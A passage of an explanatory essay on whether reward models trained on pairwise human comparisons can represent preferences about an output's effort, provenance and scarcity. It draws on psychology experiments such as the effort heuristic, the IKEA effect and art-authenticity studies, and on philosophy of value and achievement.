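# Human preferences about effort, provenance and scarcity, and whether reward models can represent them

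## What reward models learn from, and what they are not shown

People often value a thing for how hard it was to make, who made it or how few of it exist, and many still do when offered an identical thing without that history. AI developers commonly teach their systems what people want by having people compare finished outputs, then using those comparisons to build a reward model, which scores outputs to predict which ones people prefer. This method is poorly suited to capturing preferences about a thing's history. Suppose someone turning forty receives two poems that are word-for-word identical, one that a friend spent a week of evenings writing and one that a language model generated in about a second. Most people would presumably rather have the friend's, and some would be hurt to learn that a mix-up had left them with the other. A reward model normally receives only the words, so it cannot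 distinguish between the two poems.

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen distinguishes between two kinds of outcome. The culmination outcome is the final result alone, here a poem with these lines in it. The comprehensive outcome also includes the process that produced the result, here the friend and the week of evenings. *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (Sen, 1997) argues that people's preferences may depend on the process of choice, including who does the choosing. Sen thought such people can still be maximizing something, though economists would have to give up some of the regularities they usually assume. *The Idea of Justice* gives plainer examples. An arbitrary arrest is more than capture and detention. A candidate who wants to win an election fairly wants more than to win it. Hardly anyone would equate people starving to death through nobody's fault with people being deliberately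 starved to death, though the deaths are the same final result.

In Sen's examples, the process usually involves committing or avoiding a wrong, whereas generating a birthday poem wrongs nobody. So his distinction shows that preferring the friend's poem is coherent, because it is a preference between two different things, but it doesn't settle whether the preference is sensible.

### From comparisons to a score

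Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made reward models widely known. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the basic version in three steps.

Developers start with a language model that can only continue text, and train it on questions paired with good answers until it reliably answers questions. Then, for each of many prompts, the model produces two outputs and one of many human raters picks the better one. The developers use these choices to train the reward model, which is usually the same language model with a small extra layer on the end that turns its internal representation of the whole text into one number. Finally, the language model generates new outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

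The reward model replaces the raters during that last step, so anything it failed to learn from their choices is also missing from the training signal. Lambert calls this signal "at best a proxy objective" for similar reasons.

RLHF is now only one of the methods developers use to refine a language model after its initial training. For mathematics and other tasks with checkable answers, they can reward correctness directly. RLHF and related methods handle the rest, which is largely style and preferences that are hard to quantify. The birthday poem belongs in this group. Some of the related methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model and train the language model on the comparisons, but they still start from the same pairs of finished texts.

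Getting from choices to scores takes a theory of how the two relate, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It assumes that each item has some underlying strength, and that when two items meet, the chance of a judge picking the first is its share of their combined strength. If each strength is written as the exponential of a score r, the formula becomes:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

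Say a reward model gives one poem a score of 2 and a different poem a score of 1. The difference is 1, and 1 / (1 + exp(−1)) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that raters will pick the first poem 73 times in 100. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction, because only the difference matters. Fitting adjusts the model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. Here that is about 0.31 if the rater picked the first poem and 1.31 if they picked the second.

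The two birthday poems have the same prompt and the same text, so the reward model must give them the same score, and the formula predicts a probability of one half for either poem. Suppose that raters who know the history choose the friend's poem nine times in ten. The penalty on every comparison is still the logarithm of 2, about 0.69, and no adjustment to the model can change it, so the raters' preference has no effect on the fitted scores. A model that was given the history could reduce the average penalty to about 0.33.

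In practice, a comparison between two identical texts with different histories would probably never enter the data. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) describes a typical dataset as a list of triplets, each made up of a context, the response the rater preferred and the response the rater rejected. The paper defines preference only for pairs of different responses. That is reasonable if the aim is to learn which texts are better, since two copies of one text can't teach anything about that. But it also excludes the clearest case of a preference about history.

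Pukdee and colleagues also prove that when raters' choices don't follow the Bradley-Terry pattern, training still yields a score, the one whose predicted probabilities come closest, on average, to the real ones. So if some raters know who wrote what and lean towards the handmade poems, the score could reflect that lean by rewarding whatever features of the text happen to go with handmade poems, such as clumsy rhymes.

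Lambert lists only two inputs for a standard reward model, a prompt and a candidate output. A developer could write the output's history into the prompt ("my friend wrote this over a week"), and a later section formally treats what a reward function needs as input. A variant called the process reward model scores the steps in a written chain of reasoning, typically as correct, neutral or incorrect. This would catch a bad step in a proof, but the steps are more text from the same model and don't include the time a person spent writing.

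### Effort, provenance and scarcity

Three sorts of fact about the poem can change while every word of it stays put.

Effort is the time, work and difficulty involved in making something. The friend might have spent a week or ten minutes writing the same lines.

Provenance is who or what made a thing, and its history since. If a stranger had worked just as many evenings on the friend's page for a fee, the effort would be the same but the provenance would be different. The provenance would also be different if the friend had made the page but it had spent twenty years on a grandmother's kitchen wall before reaching its present owner.

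Scarcity depends on how many copies exist and who goes without one. The friend might have made only one copy, or sent the same verses to sixty people with the name changed.

Effort is part of a thing's history, so it could be filed under provenance. It is worth keeping separate because the two can favour different objects, as when a master dashes off a sketch and an amateur labours over one for a month. Scarcity depends on other objects and other people, and it can change long after a thing is made. Anyone with a photocopier can make the poem less scarce without touching the original. Sen's comprehensive outcome therefore easily includes effort and provenance, but it includes scarcity only if "outcome" is read broadly.

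Two physical objects are almost never exactly identical. Handwriting differs from print, old paper yellows, and a buyer who prefers the original may be responding to a visible difference. A copied string of text, however, is exactly the same as the original, so a comparison between two identical items is much less contrived for language model outputs than for paintings or chairs.

Experimenters test whether such facts affect people's judgments by changing what they tell people about an object while keeping the object the same. Judges are told who made the object in a labelled comparison but not in a blind one. *Strange Brew*, from the Association for Psychological Science, mentions two familiar results from taste tests: people rate Coke higher when the cup carries the brand name, and drinkers' preference for their favourite beer disappears when the labels are removed.

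The label gap is the difference in how people judge the same item when they are told different things about its provenance. If readers give the birthday poem 7.5 out of 10 when told a friend wrote it and 5.5 when told a machine did, the label gap is 2 points. If readers who see no label give it 6, then 1.5 points of the gap are credit for the friend and 0.5 is a penalty for the machine. The labels don't have to be true, and in the cleanest designs everyone reads the same poem, so one of the labels is false. There are enough experiments of this kind with AI labels to need a separate discussion.

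Raters who compare responses for reward models are usually told little about where the responses came from. On Arena, a public platform, users compare responses from two anonymous models. Even raters who know they are reading machine output can do little to express a view about that, because both responses come from a machine. If each rater takes off a point for machine authorship, both scores drop equally. The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the difference between the scores, so the data would look the same whether raters intensely disliked machine-written poems or didn't care.

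### Why the history might matter

A label gap shows that a fact about an item's history affects people's preferences, but not why. At least four explanations are possible, and they have quite different consequences for a reward model.

On the evidential reading, people care that a friend spent a week on a poem because they take it as a sign of quality. A week's work suggests that the friend threw out the bad lines. If that were the only reason people cared, a reward model that judged poems well would lose little by ignoring the week. Researchers could test this by telling people how good the poem is and seeing whether they still care how long it took.

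*Americans believe in the benevolence of nature*, a study of how far American adults think natural things are better than artificial ones, reports something close to this test. Participants made some evidential mistakes, attributing higher quality to some natural products that are in fact inferior. But many also said they preferred the natural product when the two were stipulated to be chemically identical or identical in their effects. The evidential reading can't explain that preference if participants accepted the stipulation, but they may not have. Someone who hears that two pills are chemically identical may privately suspect that the chemists missed something, and will then look like a person with a deeper attachment to nature. So although a preference that vanishes when people learn the quality was very likely evidential, one that survives might be evidential too.

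On the experiential reading, knowing the fact changes how a person experiences the thing. The poem reads differently to someone who can picture the friend crossing out a line. Researchers can test this by telling some people the fact before the experience and others just after it. If the fact is simply an extra consideration for or against the thing, it should affect both groups' judgments, but if it works by changing the experience, it can only affect the group told beforehand.

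Lee, Frederick and Ariely (2006), in *Try it, you'll like it*, did this in pubs, with ordinary beer and a "MIT brew" that was the same beer plus a few drops of balsamic vinegar. One group of patrons tasted both without being told about the vinegar, another was told before tasting, and a third was told after tasting but before giving a preference. Disclosure significantly reduced preference for the vinegar beer only when it came before the tasting. According to the Association for Psychological Science, the study involved nearly 400 patrons of two pubs in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and the pattern held in three experiments. In two of them, patrons had to choose which beer they wanted a full glass of. This strengthens the result, because patrons told after tasting were still not significantly put off by the prospect of drinking ten ounces of the vinegar beer.

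The method applies to poems better than the finding does. The vinegar was physically in the drink, whereas the week the friend spent on the poem isn't in its text. Learning about the vinegar afterwards also can't change a sip already taken, but people reread poems, and a reader who learns the truth after the first reading takes it into the second. An experimenter would therefore have to ask for a judgement soon after the first reading.

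The comparative reading is that the fact matters because it sets the owner above people who go without. It fits scarcity best, though it can also apply to provenance, since the owner of an original has something that the owners of copies lack. An experimenter can test this reading by keeping the object fixed and changing only whether other people can get one. The exclusion should be visibly random, because participants might otherwise take short supply as a sign of quality, and the test would not separate the comparative reading from the evidential one.

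*Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion* (Imas and Madarász, 2023) reports an experiment in which people stated the most they would pay for a custom T-shirt made for the study. When the experimenter announced that some participants, picked at random, would have no chance to buy it, the rest were willing to pay nearly 50% more. In a later experiment, participants would pay more for an art print as the number of people who might be barred from buying it rose, but not if they had heard that those people wanted it less than they did. This is hard to explain if scarcity merely signals quality, but it is what one would expect if people enjoy having what others want and can't have.

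The remaining reading is that people value the fact for its own sake. Philosophers call something finally valuable if it is valuable as an end, and not for what it leads to. *A Distinction in Value* (Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, 1999) argues that a thing can have final value because of its relations to other things or people. It rejects an older view that final value depends only on a thing's internal properties, which would mean that two identical poems have the same final value and that a preference between them needs some other explanation. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen also resist the suggestion that the value really belongs to a state of affairs (that a friend wrote this poem for its owner) and that the poem is only a part of it. In their view, the state of affairs gets its value from the poem. Which of the two has the value may not matter much to someone designing a reward function,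 because either way the description of what is valuable has to include the friend.

No direct evidence would identify the final reading, so the test works by ruling out the others. The two poems are in sealed envelopes, and one has to be burned. Nobody will ever open the other, no third person wants either, and the owner will forget all of this by tomorrow. If the owner still cares which envelope burns, the reason isn't the poem's quality, a wish to read it again or an advantage over someone else. The experiment would be difficult to run on real people because they can't forget on request. Even a clear result would leave other explanations possible. The owner might be acting out of loyalty to the friend, or out of a habit formed in ordinary life, where handmade things usually do differ from their copies.

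## Effort: how hard the thing was to make

When people say that a friend put a lot of effort into a poem, they may mean that the friend spent a long time on it or found it hard. Copying out a telephone directory takes weeks but isn't difficult, while a chess player can find a very difficult move in under a minute. The effort people talk about can also be their own, as when someone who has spent a month restoring a chair turns down an offer that would buy a better one.

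To make a reward model account for effort, a developer would have to look for these facts in different places. A label could record the hours the friend spent. Difficulty depends on the friend as well as the poem, since a week of evenings means something different from a published poet than from someone who last wrote verse at school. The restored chair represents the owner's own work only to the owner, and a stranger's work to everyone else, so the developer would need to know who is asking as well as what happened to the chair.

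### Hours on a label

The best-known experiments on a maker's effort vary only how long the work took, which is the easiest fact about effort to state. In *The Effort Heuristic*, Kruger and colleagues (2004) proposed that people use effort as a rule of thumb for quality, especially when quality is hard to judge directly. In their first experiment, all participants read the same poem, but half heard that the poet had spent 4 hours on it and half heard 18. The 18-hour group rated the poem higher on a combined measure of liking and quality, and guessed that a poetry magazine would pay more for it.

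The second experiment used two paintings by Deborah Kleven, *12 Lines* and *Big Abstract*. Half the participants heard that the first took 4 hours and the second 26, and the other half heard the opposite. They rated each painting separately and then compared the two. People who thought *12 Lines* had taken longer preferred it and put a higher price on it, while people who thought *Big Abstract* had taken longer tended to favor that painting instead. Participants who considered themselves art experts relied on the hours about as much as everyone else.

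In the third experiment, participants saw pictures of medieval arms and armour. They heard that the blacksmith had spent either 15 or 110 hours on the final piece, which they saw in either a sharp or a low-resolution image. They rated the piece higher when they heard it had taken 110 hours, and the stated hours made more difference when the image was poor.

That last detail is the most useful for separating the readings. The evidential reading predicts that people who treat hours as a clue to quality will rely on them more when the armour is hard to see. Someone who values the blacksmith's labour for its own sake has no reason to value it more in a bad photograph. Hours are also a reasonable clue to quality. *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks*, a 2025 review, notes that paintings and books usually improve with prolonged work, although a moment of inspiration sometimes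 produces something excellent quickly.

The finding is well known, but a later replication only partly supported it. In *"The Effort Heuristic" Revisited*, Ziano, Yeung and colleagues (2023) repeated the poem and painting experiments with participants from MTurk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They replicated the painting result but not the poem result. They then revised the poem experiment and ran it on Prolific, a similar site, with mixed results. They did not repeat the armour experiment, so their work is not evidence for or against the result with the low-resolution images.

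A difference in design may explain the split. A participant who reads one poem and is told it took 18 hours has nothing to compare the number with, and few people know how long a poem normally takes. A participant who sees two paintings, one marked 4 hours and the other 26, can compare the numbers directly and can probably guess what the experimenters are interested in. If the effect comes from this contrast, stated hours will matter most in side-by-side comparisons. Reward model data takes that form, so a developer who printed a time next to each response should expect it to influence the raters.

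People's beliefs about art also affect whether they see long hours as a good sign. Cho and Schwarz (2008), in *Of great art and untalented artists*, exposed some participants to the idea that good art takes effort and others to the idea that it takes talent. In a subtler version, they changed only whether people first judged the quality of the work or the talent of the artist. In both versions, people inferred high quality from high effort only when they had the effort idea in mind. Most people presumably believe both ideas to some degree, and a question about talent is enough to make them think of talent rather than effort.

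A deep attachment to other people's labour shouldn't depend on the order of questions in a questionnaire. So Cho and Schwarz provide good evidence that the evidential reading holds for strangers' art, though in a rather unstable form. People may have no fixed rate for converting hours into quality, and a reward model that learned one from a particular set of raters would partly be learning the wording of their instructions.

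Knowing that someone put in more effort can also make people rate the result lower. In *The effort heuristic in little-c evaluations*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied everyday creativity, which psychologists call "little-c" to distinguish it from professional creativity. They had undergraduates rate the creativity of twenty drawings from an earlier creativity test, and told them that the person had put in either high or low effort. Across three experiments, high effort went with lower ratings. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people hold different beliefs about different levels of creativity, so they praise professionals for effort but hold it against amateurs. High effort on an everyday drawing may suggest that the person was struggling for ideas.

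A birthday poem is an everyday kind of creative work, so a panel of undergraduates might rate the friend's poem lower on hearing that it took a week, while the person turning forty might be touched by the same news. These reactions are compatible because the panel is judging how creative the poem is and the recipient is reacting to what the friend did. All these experiments asked strangers about the merits of a piece of work, so participants had little reason to treat effort as anything other than evidence of those merits. None offered participants a choice between two identical poems. The results do suggest that when people judge the quality of a stranger's work, a reward model that judges quality well loses little by ignoring how long the work took.

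Struggle is harder to convey in a label than time spent. Tsay and Banaji (2011), in *Naturals and strivers*, came fairly close by varying the description of how a pianist had become good. They gave 103 professional or conservatory-trained musicians the profiles of two pianists with equal achievements, one with early signs of innate ability and the other with early signs of motivation and perseverance. The profiles differed in only three sentences. The musicians also heard a 20-second clip attributed to each pianist, but both clips came from one recording of Gwhyneth Chen playing Stravinsky.

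On nine-point scales, the musicians rated the "natural" as more talented than the "striver" (7.23 against 6.86), more likely to succeed and more worth hiring (6.99 against 6.64). They rated the striver higher only on overcoming obstacles. But when Tsay and Banaji asked them directly, the same musicians valued training (7.83) more than innate ability (7.08). In a second experiment with 184 people, experts preferred the natural but novices did not. The gaps are small, and hiring is partly a forecast, so the musicians may have thought the natural had more room to improve. Still, their ratings went against what they said they valued, which is a problem for anyone trying to learn how people value effort by asking them.

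### Work on display

Customers usually can't tell how much work a service has done unless the business shows them. Ryan Buell and Michael Norton tested the effect of showing it in *The Labor Illusion* (2011), using simulated travel websites. Some sites returned flights instantly, while others made people wait, sometimes showing the search in progress. People sometimes preferred a slow site that showed its work to an instant one, even though the results were identical. Reciprocity seemed to be part of the explanation, since participants felt that the site had worked hard for them and thought better of it in return. In a simulated dating service, however, showing effort did not make up for a bad match. *Human-made vs. AI-generated*, a 2026 study, describes the illusion as people valuing an outcome more when they infer more labour behind it, whatever its objective quality. The study also treats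 perceived effort as one way that AI labels affect judgements.

On the reciprocity reading, unlike the evidential one, effort matters because it was done for the customer. That fits the friend's week of evenings better than anything in the armour experiment does. But the travel site had no time of its own to sacrifice. People who want someone to have gone to some trouble for them will also respond to a staged delay, which an AI system could stage as easily as a travel site can. A reward model that learned this preference from people's reactions to visible effort could end up rewarding the appearance of effort.

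In *Struggle Premium*, Sultana, Islam and colleagues (2024) asked 70 people, most of them students, more directly about visible effort in human and AI art. They found that 72.9% said they would pay more for human-made creative work than for AI work. About 64% agreed that AI art lacks emotional depth or a personal touch, and about half agreed that a perfect output with no visible process feels less meaningful. When participants chose signs of effort from a list, they picked videos of the process most often, followed by time spent and written explanations. Mistakes and changes ranked lower, which is a little surprising because people often say that imperfection makes handmade things appealing.

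The 72.9% figure comes from a yes-or-no question. Respondents didn't have to name an amount or pay it, and someone willing to pay only one extra cent could answer yes. Sultana and colleagues deliberately recruited people who look at digital creative work every day or every week, so the percentages are weak evidence about the wider public. Another question offered a choice between human work with visible effort and AI work without a visible process. Because the two options differ in both maker and effort, we can't tell from the answers which of these people cared about. Sultana and colleagues conclude that signs of effort improved people's view of AI work, but they report only descriptive statistics and no comparison with people who saw the same work without those signs. Tsay and Banaji's musicians also warmly endorsed effort when asked, which is another reason for caution.

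### One's own work

Evidence from real money is easier to find when people are valuing things they made themselves. Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2012), in *The IKEA Effect*, had people assemble storage boxes, fold origami and build small Lego sets, and bid for them with their own money. For the boxes and the origami, each person named a bid, the experimenters drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that price bought the item at that price. Because the bid determines whether a person buys but not how much they pay, nobody gains by bidding less than the item is worth to them. For the Lego, pairs of participants submitted sealed bids on both sets, and the higher bidder paid their own bid.

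| What people made | Average bid by the maker | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| IKEA storage box | $0.78 | $0.48 from people who inspected a ready-built box |
| Origami crane or frog | $0.23 | $0.05 from other people for the same origami; $0.27 from other people for experts' origami |
| Lego set, built | $0.84 | $0.42 for the partner's set |
| Lego set, built and taken apart | $0.43 | $0.29 for the partner's set |
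| IKEA storage box, second experiment | $1.46 | $0.59 from people who stopped two steps short |

People who received a ready-built Lego set bid about the same for their own set ($0.32) as for their partner's ($0.26), so merely being assigned a set doesn't explain the result. Customisation doesn't explain it either, because everyone's black storage box looked the same.

The makers seem to have believed that their work was good. When another 14 students folded cranes, they bid 19 cents on average and guessed that a typical student at their university would bid 21. People who were merely fond of their own cranes would have expected lower bids from everyone else. *Work More, Then Feel More* reports a similar pattern with advertising slogans. Participants who had worked harder on a slogan rated it 4.84, against 3.95 for those who had worked less hard, but 24 independent judges saw no significant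 difference between the two sets. So the evidential reading applies here as well, with the awkward addition that the evidence misleads people. They feel the work they put in and mistake it for quality. (Sunk costs, where people stick with something because of what they have already spent on it, raise a related worry.)

People who built Lego sets and then took them apart did everything the builders did and more, and they had all the pieces in front of them, yet they no longer bid significantly more for their own sets than for their partner's. According to an older theory, effort justification, people come to value whatever they have worked for because it would be uncomfortable to have worked for nothing. If that were the whole explanation, bids should keep rising with the work. Norton and colleagues argue that the work also has to succeed. The experiment with unfinished boxes supports this,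 although it had only 39 participants and a box with two steps left really is worth slightly less than a finished one.

Later studies mostly find some version of the effect but disagree about its cause. *The IKEA Effect. A Conceptual Replication* (Sarstedt, Neubert and Barth, 2017) found that people would pay more for products they had assembled, and identified the mechanism as psychological ownership, the feeling that a thing is one's own. *When and how does labour lead to love?* (Marsh, Kanngiesser and Hood, 2018) found the effect in five- and six-year-olds but not in three- and four-year-olds. The children stuck foam pieces and googly eyes onto a monster to match a model, and rated it and an identical one on a five-point scale of smiley faces. Among the older children, the rating rose by 0.82 points for the monster they had built and by 0.36 for the identical one. When they only played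 a board game with a monster, its rating rose hardly more than the identical one's. In a second group of children the same age, the difference after building was even larger, 0.94 points against 0.13.

Marsh and colleagues then varied how much effort the children put in, and it made no difference. Ownership alone could not explain the effect either, which seems to conflict with Sarstedt and colleagues' conclusion. Marsh and colleagues suggest that children come to connect the things they make with their sense of who they are, starting at around five. Building a monster took less than a minute and a half, so "effort" may be the wrong word for what the children valued. They seem to have cared about having made it themselves, regardless of how hard it was.

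In *MyPortfolio* (Brunner, Gamm and Mill, 2022), a preregistered experiment, people who built their own financial portfolio became more attached to it but didn't value it more highly or trade it differently. This makes sense if the IKEA effect comes partly from misjudging quality, since a portfolio's worth is largely numerical and so harder to misjudge. *IKEA Effect vs. Trophy Effect* (Bühren and Pleßner, 2024) compared making a thing with winning it. For paper planes, winning raised the value more. For more expensive 3-D puzzles, the losers' negative emotions drove the result. Some of the pride people take in an object is therefore probably comparative, and an experiment in which everyone succeeds at making the same box won't measure that part.

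### Is difficulty worth anything?

Even if people often overrate what they have made, they could still be right that doing something hard is worthwhile. The philosopher Gwen Bradford defends that view in *Achievement* (2015). On her account, an achievement consists of a difficult process and a product that the person competently causes by going through that process. Difficulty depends on how much intense effort the task takes, so walking to the end of the street can be an achievement for someone recovering from surgery but not much of one for a healthy neighbour. The competence requirement excludes luck. Someone who presses buttons at random until a safe opens has not achieved much, however long it took, because they did not understand how their actions would open it.

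The value of an achievement can't lie entirely in its product. A climber and a passenger in a cable car both end up at the top of the mountain, so if the climb is worth more than the ride, the extra value must come from how the climber got there. Bradford explains this with a perfectionist theory of value, on which it is good for people to exercise characteristically human capacities, and to exercise them well. She counts reason and the will among these capacities. Doing something difficult means exercising the will intensely, so difficulty is part of what makes an achievement valuable, and not just something people put up with to get it. This is a version of the final reading, although the value belongs to the activity and to the life of the person doing it. The week of evenings is the friend's achievement, and Bradford's argument doesn't explain why the person turning forty should care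 about it.

Critics can object that pointless difficulty adds nothing. If difficulty were good in itself, someone digging a garden pond would do better to use a teaspoon than a spade. Digging with a teaspoon takes great willpower, but most people would say that the digger had wasted the summer.

A defender of Bradford's view can answer that difficulty is one good among many and that other goods easily outweigh it. The digger gave up a summer that could have gone to something else, quite possibly something just as hard and more worth doing. Likewise, a scientist who took the slow route to a vaccine to make it a greater achievement would be doing something terrible, because people would die in the meantime, but the difficulty could still count for a little. This answer is consistent, but it gives no positive reason to think that using a teaspoon adds anything to the achievement. Many people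 would probably still think it added nothing even if the digger had endless summers to spare.

Games support Bradford's view better. Bernard Suits, in *The Grasshopper* (1978), described playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer could walk over and drop the ball in the hole, but that would defeat the purpose. The golfer's difficulty is as unnecessary as the pond digger's. The difference seems to be that the golfer wants to get the ball in the hole by hitting it with a club, whereas the digger presumably just wanted a pond. So the objection leaves standing the claim that difficulty adds value when overcoming it is part of what the person set out to do. This is weaker than Bradford's claim, since it makes the value depend on the person's aims. It would also mean that someone who dug with a teaspoon for a bet is like the golfer, which seems about right.

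Pleasure in the moment doesn't fully explain why people pursue difficult things. Golfers may simply enjoy golf, but people also pursue plenty of difficult things that they don't much enjoy at the time. Norton and colleagues cite research in which people rated their jobs among both their least pleasurable and their most rewarding activities. This doesn't prove that the difficulty is what makes jobs rewarding, since jobs also provide money, company and a sense of being useful.

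The IKEA effect is weak support for Bradford's theory, which implies that harder achievements are worth more. Assembling a box is easy, and the children in Marsh and colleagues' study were indifferent to how much work they had done. People may value both having made something and having done something hard, but these are different preferences.

### The assistant that finishes the task

Suppose someone has filled in all but five answers of a Saturday crossword. She sends a photo of the grid to an AI assistant and says she is stuck on 14 across. The assistant replies with the whole grid, correctly completed. In Sen's terms, the culmination outcome is perfect, but it is nearly worthless, since the newspaper will print the same grid in a few days. She wanted to solve the crossword herself, and she can no longer solve the last five clues because she has seen the answers.

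Refusing to help wouldn't serve her either. In Norton and colleagues' second box experiment, people who had to stop two steps short bid less than half as much as people who finished, so a solver who stays stuck may get little satisfaction from her morning's effort. The best reply is probably a hint, perhaps that the definition is at the end of the clue, which helps her progress and leaves the solving to her. Norton and colleagues did not test what happens when someone else completes the last two steps, which is the situation an assistant creates. That experiment would be cheap to run.

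According to Norton and colleagues, American housewives in the 1950s at first resisted instant cake mixes because the mixes made baking too easy, so manufacturers changed the recipe to make the cook add an egg. Sales may have improved for other reasons too. An assistant could do something similar by filling in four of the five answers and leaving the solver an easy one. That might be enough if she wants the feeling of having finished the crossword herself, but it is worth almost nothing if she wants the achievement in Bradford's sense, and she might reasonably feel patronised. A developer looking only at satisfaction ratings collected a minute later could struggle to tell these cases apart.

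Ordinary preference data is poorly suited to detecting the loss, because the rater who compares a hint with a completed grid is usually not the person doing the crossword. The rater has no stake in solving the remaining clues, so the completed grid looks more helpful. If the prompt says "just a hint, please", a careful rater will mark the full solution down, and the reward model can learn to do the same because the request is in the text. If the prompt gives only the clue, the rater has to guess what the solver wanted. Having users rate responses themselves would help somewhat, although a user frustrated by a clue may be grateful for the solution now and regret it later.

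A novel is a harder case, because the product is worth something as well. Suppose a writer who has worked on a book for six years asks an assistant to fix a plot hole in chapter 20, and the assistant writes the rest of the book, chapters 20 to 34. Readers may like the new chapters. The writer can delete them, but she has now read an ending she didn't think of, and whatever she writes next will be partly a reaction to it.

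Researchers who study writing with AI mostly measure psychological ownership. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) raises the concern that writing tools may trade authorship for efficiency if people feel less attached to, and less responsible for, what they write with them. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) reviews earlier experiments that partly support this concern. People felt less ownership when the AI acted as the writer than when it acted as an editor, and more when they worked the AI's suggestions into the text by hand than when the software inserted them. In a study of postcards, participants felt little ownership of messages that an AI had written in full, yet they did not name the AI as the author.

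In another of these earlier experiments, Joshi and Vogel found that participants who wrote longer prompts felt more ownership of the resulting stories. A longer prompt takes more work, but it also contains more of the writer's ideas, so the result doesn't settle whether effort or influence is responsible. *Vibe Interventions* (2026) reports earlier research that points towards influence. Giving people more influence over a generated text increased their sense of ownership, but personalising the text alone did not. This suggests that even if an assistant had read all the novelist's drafts and could imitate her perfectly, its chapters might not feel like hers. The finding also fits Bradford's requirement that the person competently cause the product, since a text can resemble a writer's style without her having written it.

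Some losses from using an assistant are easier to describe and don't require a theory of achievement. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) associates ChatGPT use with higher performance among programming students, but also with lower retention and reduced ownership. A student who wanted to learn to program would care about these losses even if they saw no value in the struggle itself. A reward model that scored only the finished code would count the student's session with ChatGPT as a success.

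Low ownership isn't always a loss, though. Someone can be delighted to have a tedious report out of the way without feeling that it is theirs. The same paper on programming students cites research in which people felt less ownership of AI-generated creative writing, such as poems, than of more technical writing, such as emails, and were sometimes willing to claim authorship of text they didn't feel they owned. One plausible explanation is that people feel an email is theirs if it conveys what they meant, but need to have found the words themselves to feel that way about a poem. Even that depends on the person. A novelist with a contract and a Friday deadline may want the assistant to write chapters 20 to 34, and could send the same request as the novelist who wanted to write them herself. Unless the assistant knew more about them, it would have to ask which they wanted.

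## Provenance: who made it and what has happened to it

Readers can care about who wrote a poem as much as its writer does. Suppose the person turning forty learns that the friend copied the poem word for word from an old magazine, wrote it but had a print shop produce and post the card, or took it from a flatmate's notebook without asking. Each discovery would probably spoil the present a little, though for a different reason.

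Provenance covers who made a thing, whether a particular person touched it, and whether it is an original or a copy. It also covers the moral history of its production, meaning whether the people involved consented, what they earned and what conditions they worked in. These usually go together. For example, a painter who thinks up a picture also handles the canvas and gets the money, so experimenters who want to separate the parts have to give participants unusual scenarios.

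### Copies and coincidences

In *Art and authenticity*, Newman and Bloom (2012) ran five experiments on why people value original artworks more than identical duplicates. One explanation they considered was that people value the original as a unique creative act. The other was contagion, the belief that an object picks up some special quality from a person who touches it.

*The psychology behind the appeal of original artwork* (Jarrett, 2012) describes an experiment in which 180 people estimated the value of two unfamiliar paintings of the same covered bridge. Half heard that two artists had happened to paint the same scene. The others heard that the second artist had seen the first painting and copied it. Everyone heard that only one of each painting existed. People who thought the similarity was a coincidence tended to give the two paintings similar values, while those who thought the second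 was a copy valued it especially low and the first especially high.

The participants had seen both pictures, so they learned nothing from the story about how either one looked, and the number of each was fixed. That leaves the act of creation as the obvious explanation, but creating the original also took more effort, since a copyist doesn't have to work out the composition. Oddly, the first painting gained value from being copied, although its painter did the same thing in both stories. Participants may partly have been exaggerating a contrast between the two pictures.

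In another of the experiments, 256 people read about a sculptor making a bronze or a craftsman making furniture, either largely by hand or with machinery. Participants valued the sculpture much more when the sculptor had worked by hand, and this effect was larger when he made only one. Working by hand mattered far less for the furniture.

Handwork also suggests effort, but *The duality of art* (Newman, 2013) reports that when participants heard that two artworks had taken the same total effort, they still gave a higher value to the one the artist had touched. They also valued an authorised reproduction less if the artist's assistant had made it than if the artist had. A reproduction isn't a new creative act whoever makes it, so this result favours contagion as the explanation, although participants may have suspected that the assistant was less skilled. Neither pattern appeared for comparable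 objects that weren't art.

Newman and Bloom suggest that an object's history matters less the more its function matters, according to a summary of their work by the artists' organisation a-n. A chair has to hold someone up, and if it does, it matters little who made it. If the same is true of text, ignoring who wrote it would reduce a reward model's accuracy only a little for spreadsheet formulas but more for eulogies.

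All these participants were estimating what things are worth, and someone who liked the copied bridge as much as the original would still know that copies sell for less. The legal scholar Amy Adler (2023) argues that the art market's norm of authenticity is artificial, often arbitrary and "ultimately a mutually agreed upon fiction". On her view, people who value a copy less might just be showing that they know the convention.

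In *The Vanity of Small Differences*, Liao, Meskin and Fletcher (2020) asked 286 visitors to a Grayson Perry exhibition in Leeds about the artistic quality of six tapestries, rather than their price. Perry had designed them on a computer, and a Belgian firm wove each one in about five hours on computer-operated looms. Visitors who agreed more strongly that the tapestries contained Perry's "true essence" also rated them higher as art. Average agreement with such statements was around 5 on a seven-point scale, even though Perry had not woven the tapestries himself.

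This is a correlation, and someone who loves a tapestry may agree with anything flattering about it. Liao and colleagues planned an experiment in which half the visitors would read about the looms before rating the tapestries and half afterwards. The order made little difference, and some visitors ignored the instruction not to turn back. Still, most visitors can't have taken Perry's essence to mean something his fingers left on the wool.

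### Kennedy's sweater

The clearest attempts to isolate the effect of physical contact involve celebrities' belongings. In *Celebrity Contagion and the Value of Objects*, Newman, Diesendruck and Bloom (2011) compared three reasons for wanting them: the object reminds the owner of the celebrity, other people would pay for it, or it carries some remnant of the celebrity (contagion). They concluded that market demand plays a role but contagion is the critical factor.

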